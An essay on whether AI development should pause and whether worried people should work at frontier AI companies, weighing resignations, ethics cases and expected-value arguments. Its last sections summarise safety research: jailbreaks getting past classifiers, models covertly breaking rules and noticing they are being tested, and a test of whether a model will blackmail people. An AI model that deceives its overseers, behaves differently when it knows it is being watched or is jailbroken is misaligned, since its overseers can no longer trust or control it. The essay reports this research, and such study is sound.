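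Those who want a pause can reply that investors would buy fewer chips if there were no new models to train, and that an agreement could also limit chips or lift the restrictions in stages. The computing power that built up would also do less harm if safety research had advanced during the pause. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies use it for alignment. The objection is a good one against a short, unprepared pause, but weaker against one with staged limits and a research programme.

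A pause would also delay cures that could save lives. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to six million more deaths. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so by a simple count of people now alive, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Someone who takes a 10% risk seriously should expect a well-used year to do that easily, but a badly designed pause might not, and it might even raise the risk. Researchers could also keep using today's models during a pause, and Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, thinks those models alone could transform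 medicine.

Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban, would most naturally object that a conditional promise gives each company an excuse to continue, since every chief executive can make it, point to the others and carry on. The objection is partly right, because the promise requires nothing of a company until all the others have acted. A company could show that it meant the promise by saying exactly what it would stop, opening its data centres to trial inspections, and asking Congress for an exemption from competition law. If it did none of these, critics would be right to suspect that the promise was an excuse.

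Others want companies to stop even if their rivals don't. Scott Alexander calls this position "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" and argues against it. He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and he fears that if the most careful companies and employees leave first, the least careful will build AI without them. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who leave a lab and sound the alarm clearly have an effect. Even if a chief executive waits for rivals to stop, employees can still resign.

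## Should worried people work inside the companies?

Employees who fear what their company is building can act without waiting for the chief executive to stop. Some protesters have called on them to quit since at least May 2024, when a sign at a San Francisco protest urged OpenAI's staff to do so. Jacob Coxon asked for less when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He asked researchers at AI companies to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). David Krueger of Evitable doubts that many of them are listening. At the November protest, he said some Anthropic workers had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", IBTimes UK reported.

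When a chief executive stops development, the whole company leaves the AI race, but an employee who quits removes only herself. If she was more careful than most of her colleagues, the company becomes slightly less careful without her.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue anyway, and if George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

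If only consequences matter, George should take the job. Suppose the zealous chemist would advance the weapons by ten units a year and George by only six. By accepting, George supports his family and slows the research by four units a year. His distress counts against the job, but not by much.

Williams doubted that this was the right answer. He thought each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, whereas counting only outcomes would make George as responsible for the other man's research as for his own. Williams also thought that people build their lives around their deepest commitments. He wrote that demanding George give up his commitments because of what somebody else plans to do is "an attack on his integrity". By integrity he meant that a person's actions come from his own convictions.

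People who would decide by counting consequences can reply that George is putting his own integrity ahead of the weapons' future victims. Williams took this objection seriously. In a companion case, captors will kill twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen go free. Williams thought that Jim should perhaps shoot, but denied that this was obvious. So integrity can give way when enough lives are at stake, and someone who believes AI could kill everyone may see their situation as closer to Jim's than to George's.

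George's situation is most like that of a worried person who is offered a job making models more capable. But Williams gave the laboratory only one vacancy. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that high salaries and fast hiring suggest AI companies are short of talent. If the laboratory would hire both chemists, George adds six units a year instead of preventing four. The article adds that a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, which is a reason to decline if the work is harmful.

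George also helps only by working less zealously than his replacement would. An AI researcher who joined in order to work slowly would be deceiving her employer, and probably wouldn't keep the job for long.

A safety researcher is in a different position, because she believes in her own work but fears the organisation around it. She is more like a chemist hired to develop antidotes at a laboratory that makes poisons. If reducing the danger from AI is the main commitment of her life, Williams's point about integrity may even favour taking the job. She still has to ask whether her work will make the company more willing to build dangerous systems.

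### The case for joining

80,000 Hours calls the choice "complicated" but thinks some safety jobs at frontier companies are among the most useful anywhere. Inside a company, a researcher may get stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. People who write safety policies can talk to those who must follow them. Some jobs, such as protecting a model from theft, probably help no matter how responsible the company is.

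80,000 Hours is more cautious about influence. It says the hope of changing a company's culture or decisions probably should not be a big reason to join, and that internal complaints and resignations often make no difference. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, where he wrote about how AI systems might seek power. He then took a job at Anthropic helping to write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought the task suited his skills and would matter more as models became more powerful. He also wanted to see from the inside how a frontier company works, after years of writing about such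 companies from a distance.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because an AI company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as studying frightening behaviour in the newest models and telling the world about it. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, though he admits this test can mislead, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else. He doesn't think a company's overall effect decides whether someone should work there. He knows people who work on safety at companies he considers worse than Anthropic, and he believes they are right to be there.

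He also negotiated his freedom to speak. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his own work there, but he can write about anything else, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He tells the communications staff what he plans to publish on AI. If he finds he can't write as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

### What Carlsmith concedes

Few critics of Anthropic have been harsher than Carlsmith was when he joined the company. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He writes that Anthropic might cause or help cause the disaster, and that "everyone who chooses to work there should face this fact directly". He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

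He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. In his view, a wiser and better-coordinated world would not let any company try, including Anthropic. He supports the right kind of global ban on building it until people understand much better how to do so safely. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

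His own job might not help much either. He has some sympathy for the argument that most of the extinction risk from misaligned AI comes from systems that disobey their instructions. If that is right, writing better instructions may not reduce that risk.

These concessions make his position honest, but they raise the standard for his work. Someone who thinks an enterprise should not exist needs a good reason to believe that his own part in it does more good than harm. Carlsmith's reasons are plausible, though he says he is not sure. He promises to admit the mistake and leave if he concludes he was wrong.

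### The case for staying out

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who join the companies to do safety research misunderstand the companies' incentives. The danger, it argues, is that most safety work there "enables or excuses continued scaling" and leaves the hard parts of alignment unsolved, not that managers will force safety researchers to make models more capable.

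Safety work can help sell a product. Customers want models that do what they ask, and reinforcement learning from human feedback helped companies provide them. 80,000 Hours accepts this but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall. Research that shows safety methods failing is less open to this objection because it gives critics evidence against the company, but the company can publish such results and continue training models.

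Safety staff also improve the company's reputation, which can help it recruit people who make its models more powerful. Coxon, for example, joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, according to State of AI. He worked on pretraining rather than safety. This first stage of training does much to determine how capable a model becomes.

Money can distort people's judgement too. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Much of the pay at such companies comes as shares, so an employee who persuades the company to delay a model may make herself poorer. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so anyone who held $5 million in shares at the opening price lost about $640,000 that day. A public listing makes it easier for employees to end the conflict by selling their shares,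 though they usually have to wait before they can sell.

Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict either. An Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that the company matches early employees' share donations three to one, on up to half of their holdings. Someone who plans to donate to good causes this way has an unselfish reason to want a high share price.

Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for now. He gave weight to what he could donate, his own security and his family. Another employee said the value of his shares hardly affects his decisions, and that his friends, status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge probably bias him more. A reader replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. Both are probably right, in which case selling the shares would help but wouldn't remove the social pressure.

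### Coxon and Kokotajlo

Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic, his other employer, understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. In his posts, published in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he called this an arrogant gamble that a private company had no business starting. He asked researchers whether they would want to begin training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

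In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

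Several colleagues who stayed agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Hubinger and Coxon therefore agree that the risk is serious and that the company is sincere, but they differ over whether that is a reason to stay. Their jobs may partly explain the difference, since Coxon's work made models more capable and Hubinger's is meant to make them safe.

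Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024. On his profile on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", or artificial general intelligence. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

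That May, after Vox reported on the agreements, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from their agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

Kokotajlo's willingness to lose so much money is good evidence that he was sincere. Coxon's early exit is also evidence of sincerity, though weaker. Their choices don't show that either of them is right about the future. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of next year, a prediction that people will soon be able to check.

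### Joseph Rotblat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He hoped the Allies would need theirs only to deter Hitler. He learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left the project by the end of the year. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they argued about its use, and others because they feared for their careers.

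Rotblat's reason for joining depended on a fact that could change, and he left when it did. An AI researcher who says she works at her company because of OpenAI or China could apply the same test by deciding in advance what news about them would make her leave. Her decision will be harder than his because her company's rivals have not given up.

Rotblat's departure didn't delay the bomb, which the project tested less than seven months later. He didn't warn anyone either, because security officers suspected him of spying and he agreed not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Scientists who stayed and objected also failed. In July 1945 about 70 of them signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The government used it the next month. Rotblat had more influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences,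 which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### What have insiders changed?

OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements is one of the clearest cases of insiders changing a company. The change required people who refused to sign the agreements, documents that proved the practice, and a journalist willing to publish them. The result was modest: former employees were freer to speak, but no model became safer.

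Employees have forced bigger decisions by acting together. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and made a pledge against AI weapons, which it dropped in 2025.

In the most dramatic case, however, employees acted in support of their chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days, with a mostly new board. Many of the staff also had money at stake, because his dismissal put a planned sale of their shares at risk. A frontier company evidently cannot ignore a threat to quit from most of its workforce, but the 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July made no such threat.

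Other insiders have had influence through their ordinary work. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude about two months after Carlsmith arrived, and credits him with writing significant parts of it. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution, which is close to what he wrote before he joined. His influence on the text is well documented, but it is harder to know how far the text influences Claude's behaviour when the stakes are high.

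Hubinger publicly admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This may have influenced the company's prospectus, but only the people who drafted it could confirm that.

Insiders have also failed. OpenAI's superalignment team never got the computing power the company had promised it in writing, even though Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, helped lead the team. If people that senior could not hold OpenAI to its promise, a new recruit should not expect to.

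The evidence about pressure inside the companies is thinner. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* notes that he gave no concrete examples. According to The American Bazaar, Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, reportedly complained in an internal message as he left OpenAI that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI. Neither account shows that a company suppressed a safety concern.

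Claims of success need the same caution. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities prompted "meaningful clarifications and commitments", but does not say what these were. It also mentions people who left and used what they had learned. Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape control. Both are real achievements, but 80,000 Hours chose them as good examples, and such lists rarely include people who joined a company and changed nothing.

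Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than earlier ones. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post got over 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million. He attributes the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the months before Coxon resigned. Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei called for slower development, but he gave other reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face. The order of events therefore doesn't show that Coxon changed Amodei's mind.

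The law now protects some insiders who speak up. Ordinary whistleblower rules mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies in a public letter to let staff raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports, and prohibits them from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger if their job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. That protection would probably not have covered a researcher like Coxon, who trained models.

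### What should move a person one way or the other?

The role matters more than the employer. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid most jobs at frontier companies, including sales, communications, recruitment and work on more capable models, unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics make a similar distinction. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* argues that the company makes everyone's death both sooner and more likely. Samin objects to people working on capabilities there but has no strong view on alignment jobs. However, 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles.

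Safety staff are probably the most likely to listen to the protesters' appeal to quit, but the race would slow most if the staff who make models more capable quit. A protester who wants to reduce the danger should therefore aim the appeal at people in jobs like Coxon's.

Someone who takes a safety job needs to be able to refuse an assignment and to leave. That requires savings that don't depend on the company's shares, and friends whose incomes don't depend on them either. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggested that employees publicly commit to "red lines" that would make them leave. Such lines are hard to draw. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop if a system capable of unlimited harm showed concrete signs of malice. In less clear cases, his decision would depend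 on whether stopping would persuade anyone else. An employee can set a simpler limit, such as leaving if the company hides a serious test result.

Freedom to speak is the easiest condition to check. Before accepting an offer, a candidate can ask for terms like Carlsmith's in writing and read the exit agreement. Hubinger's remarks suggest that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of frank public comment, but he is senior and hard to replace. Anyone who can't get such terms, or couldn't afford to walk away, would do better at a government institute or an independent group such as METR. The pay is usually lower, but METR's researchers have worked inside Anthropic without becoming its employees.

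## Is it worth a few people working on safety when so much is uncertain?

In May 2015, a few months before OpenAI was founded, people who feared advanced AI and people who doubted the danger wanted nearly the same thing. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander (2015) described the sceptics as wanting "a couple of bright people" to start on preliminary parts of the problem, without panic or attempts to ban AI research, and joked that the believers wanted the same.

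To support this, he quoted Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab and was probably the most vocal sceptic, as saying that people should design precautions even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off. He also quoted Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who thought the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Sceptics and believers differed mainly over timing. Many sceptics expected to deal with the problem when it arrived, while believers feared that an AI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to prepare.

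The AI safety field was tiny in 2015, when GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research grants.

The protesters ended the agreement that AI research shouldn't be banned. In 2015, Alexander wholeheartedly agreed that anyone who demanded such bans was "an idiot", but he now supports a global pause. Both camps also believed then that human-level AI was far off and that nobody could see a path to it. Once companies seemed to have found one, a ban looked much less foolish to people who had always feared human-level AI.

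The agreement that somebody should work on the problem has lasted better. Most researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey wanted more safety research. In a separate survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who care about the subject are probably more likely to answer such surveys. But even most doubters do not argue that nobody should study the danger, and are more likely to argue that the work achieves little or that something else deserves the effort more.

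### Deciding without agreed odds

Decisions about AI involve deep uncertainty, which means that people neither know nor agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A roulette player, by contrast, knows the odds. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would resist control, and their estimates of the chance of disaster run from almost nothing to more than half. They also disagree about whether human extinction would be bad, since, as Yampolskiy points out, some AI researchers would be content for more advanced beings to replace humanity.

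In a 2003 book, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed methods for making decisions under uncertainty. They advise planners to look for options that do tolerably well in many plausible futures, and to revise them as evidence comes in, rather than calculate the best option for a single forecast. London's flood planners work this way. They do not know how far the sea will rise this century, so they keep several defences in reserve and use measurements to decide when to build.

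The case for having a few people work on safety is that the stakes are high, few people do the work, learning early is valuable, and little is lost if the worry turns out to be wrong.

The stakes are the easiest part of the case to establish, since extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. But high stakes alone don't favour safety research over any other response, such as prayer, so its supporters also have to show that it can help.

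The history of the ozone layer shows how valuable early research can be. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Three British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol two years later. They could act quickly because a small field had already worked out the likely cause. This is a favourable example, since people remember the early warnings that came true and forget many that didn't.

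The effort is also cheap by the industry's standards. Employing 1,100 safety workers at $200,000 each would cost $220 million a year, less than 2% of what Anthropic alone spent to run its business in 2025. However, those people could have done something else useful, and their work could backfire.

### How many people is "a few"?

A tally from September 2025 counted about 1,100 full-time workers at AI safety organisations and teams, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related tasks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since.

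The true number is probably higher. The tally left out many university researchers and Chinese groups, though it also included some institutes where only some of the staff work on advanced AI. It counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, while Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, later found 119 people there doing safety work of all kinds.

Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column by Parmy Olson, reported that Glass.ai had searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%, using a broad definition that included people on temporary fellowships. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but declined to give their own figures. Many of the other employees sell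 or support products rather than build models, so 3% understates safety's share of the research staff. Even if the true number were three times as high, safety staff would be only about a tenth of the workforce.

An extra worker usually matters more in a small field, because the first people can take the most promising problems. If each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of progress, one more person adds about a third as much to a field of 1,100 as to a field of 400. The argument from scarcity therefore still has some force, but the field's growth since 2022 has weakened it.

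That growth may soon speed up. By one estimate, training fellowships in AI safety will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than the whole field employed a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Senior researchers who can choose good problems and supervise beginners are harder to find, as are experienced managers who can run a growing institute. A talented graduate may add less than the small size of the field suggests, because senior staff may not have time to train her.

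### A sum with invented numbers

If 1,000 person-years of safety work lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, they would save an average of 820,000 lives among 8.2 billion people, or 820 per person-year. Almost no other job saves so many. If the effect were a thousand times smaller, a person-year would save 0.82 lives, which is still a good year's work but no longer extraordinary.

These are expected lives, meaning the number of lives multiplied by the probability of saving them. The 1,000 person-years save everyone in a very few possible futures, but make no difference to humanity's survival in the rest.

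The calculation first assumes that the risk of extinction is large enough for the work to reduce it by 1 in 10,000 (0.01 percentage points). If the risk is 10%, that reduction removes a thousandth of it. If the risk is only 0.1%, the same reduction removes a tenth, which is a lot to expect from 1,000 person-years. It would be fairer to assume that the work removes a thousandth of whatever risk exists. At a risk of 0.1%, a person-year then saves 8.2 lives.

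It also leaves out what else the money could do. Charity evaluators estimate that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, so the $200,000 that pays for a year of safety work could save about 40 people instead. If the work removes a thousandth of the risk, it is the better use of the money only when the risk of extinction is above about 0.5%. Two donors who agree about everything else should therefore choose differently if one puts the risk at 10%, which favours safety research, and the other at 0.1%, which favours malaria programmes.

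The most important assumption is that safety work helps. It might instead speed up AI, or persuade a government that the problem is under control. The table shows the expected lives saved per person-year if the work lowers the risk, or raises it by the same amount.

| Size of the effect of 1,000 person-years | Certain to help | 60% likely to help, 40% to harm | 50% likely to help, 50% to harm | 45% likely to help, 55% to harm |
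|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 820 | 164 | 0 | −82 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8.2 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.08 |

If the work is as likely to harm as to help, its expected value is zero however high the stakes are. If it is slightly more likely to harm, higher stakes increase the expected harm. Safety workers don't need to be nearly certain that they are helping, though. With the larger effect, the work beats the malaria programme once the chance that it helps exceeds about 52%, but it is hard to know whether the chance is 52% or 48%.

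### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Nick Bostrom later retold it as a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. An unarmed man asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the man keeps raising the offer. Suppose Pascal gives the promise a one in a quadrillion chance, and the man offers ten quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is ten happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. But the rule of always choosing the highest expected gain must be wrong somewhere, because people who followed it would hand their wallets to anyone who promised enough.

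A reader raised this objection in the first comment under Alexander's post. Another reader replied that the chance of disaster from AI isn't tiny, since many researchers take it seriously. That is correct but incomplete, because a person deciding what to do also needs to know the chance that her own work will change the outcome. In the invented example, that chance is 1 in 10 million for each year of work.

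People often act on chances that small. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that a voter in one of the closest states had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election. Few people think that a voter who cares about the result has fallen for a mugger's trick. But we know how one vote can decide an election, and forecasters can estimate the odds from past results. There are plausible ways for safety research to matter, but no record of past extinctions to check them against, so its odds are much less certain.

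Some advocates do argue like Pascal's mugger. Yampolskiy multiplies "even a tiniest probability" by "the infinite value of the Universe" to answer people who think superintelligence is almost certainly impossible. The same multiplication would support any project with any chance of saving the universe, including two projects with opposite aims. The case for safety research is stronger without this argument, and should rest on a chance of disaster that a reasonable person could defend and on the lives of people who already exist.

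### Do people know whether they are helping?

Hilary Greaves's 2016 philosophy paper *Cluelessness* examines a deeper difficulty, which is that every act has consequences nobody can foresee. Helping someone across the road may delay a driver, change when he gets home and so change which children are later born. Greaves thinks people can set such effects aside, because they have no more reason to expect a bad surprise from helping than from not helping.

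Other cases are harder because there are reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. For example, a charity that prevents deaths from malaria may also change the size of the population, and through that the economy and the environment decades later. Someone who is clueless in this way may have no single probability that her act helps, only a range.

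Safety research seems to be such a case. Suppose a careful person can say only that her work has between a 45% and a 60% chance of helping. With the larger effect in the table, a year of her work is worth anywhere from minus 82 to plus 164 lives, so she cannot use the calculation to decide what to do.

One reply is that doing nothing also has unforeseen consequences, as does a career in medicine or a gift to a malaria charity. If uncertainty about consequences is a reason to avoid safety research, it is also a reason to avoid almost everything else. That is a fair reason not to single out safety research, but it doesn't show that the research does any good.

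A more useful reply is to compare kinds of safety work. Protecting a dangerous model from thieves or writing a clear test of whether a model will blackmail people could backfire in fewer obvious ways than making models more obedient, which also makes them easier to sell. Someone unsure whether "AI safety" helps overall may still have good reason to think that a particular project does. They can also favour work that reduces that uncertainty, such as studying whether a popular safety method fails in larger models.

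### Does safety research speed up AI?

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop and which then helped companies sell their models. The example is old, but the same thing could happen with any method that makes a model more reliable.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* blames the race between companies more than any method. The critic complained to 80,000 Hours that it listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under "AI Safety" without warning applicants of OpenAI's risky past behaviour, and that some of the jobs weren't about safety.

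These are good reasons to be careful about what counts as safety work. They are weaker evidence that the research itself is harmful, because much of it is done in universities, government institutes and nonprofits that don't sell models. Before they start, researchers can also ask who would use a result first. Every company will immediately want a method that makes an AI agent finish more of its tasks, while a method for catching an agent that cheats will appeal mostly to people who want to control it.

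### How much is the future worth?

Some supporters of safety research count future generations as well as people now alive. If humanity could last for millions of years, preventing extinction might save trillions of lives, and even a tiny reduction in risk would outweigh almost anything else. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such estimates are far too high.

His simplest argument, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), assumes that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century and that each century it survives is worth the same amount. The expected number of future centuries is then (1 − r)/r, which is 4 when the risk is 20%. If people cut the risk in this century alone by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, the expected number rises to 0.82 × 5, or 4.1, a gain of a tenth of a century.

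If the risk of extinction is the same every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century to humanity's expected future, however high the risk is. At a risk of 50%, the cut raises the expected number of centuries from 1 to 1.1, and at 2% it raises it from 49 to 49.1. Reducing risk in a very dangerous world is therefore unlikely to bring astronomical benefits, because whoever survives this century will probably die out in one of the next few.

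People get an enormous figure only if they assume that the danger is temporary. If the risk were 20% in this century and 0.01% in each one afterwards, survivors could expect about 10,000 more centuries, and cutting this century's risk to 18% would add about 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. Some people expect aligned superintelligence to make the world that safe. Thorstad finds little evidence for such a sharp and lasting fall in risk. In a later paper, he adds that many estimates ignore other threats to humanity and the possibility that the population will shrink.

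Thorstad's argument is a strong objection to claims that safety research is worth trillions of lives. It does little to weaken the example above, which counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today. But he also doubts that the risk from AI is high, and if he is right about that, the malaria programme may do more good than safety research.

### Does it distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru and others argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Yampolskiy replies to similar objections that a safe superintelligence might solve the world's other problems, so money spent on making it safe indirectly helps with those problems. His argument will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence to arrive soon and be that useful, and it offers little to someone who loses a job this year because of a biased hiring program.

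There is better evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants generally worried more about those immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments tested public opinion, so they cannot show whether a regulator with a small staff would neglect one subject for the other.

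Technical work on present and future harms also overlaps. A model that flatters its users, invents facts or reveals private information does harm now, and a much more capable model that deceived people could do far more. Advocates for today's victims and researchers worried about extinction compete for some of the same grants, but they often want the same tests and the same access to models.

### What has the research produced?

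In early 2025 Anthropic reported a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, for example with chemical weapons. It trained separate programs, called classifiers, to screen what goes into a model and what comes out. In a test, 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against a protected one. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but they increased the computing power needed to run the model by almost 24%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the system, four people got through every stage within a week.

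In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported training two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this explained part of the improvement.

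The third result comes from research done by AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that people already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), social bias and power seeking. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, and posted the result where the other agents could build on it.

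The researchers measured each failure with three to five tests. A method's score on a test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, so raising a model from 60% to 80% scored one half. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on any one of the tests. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

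On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, but they were far from complete. In some of the sycophancy runs, the agents closed only about a quarter of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not revise an idea after seeing its results, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

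An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that trained the models, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

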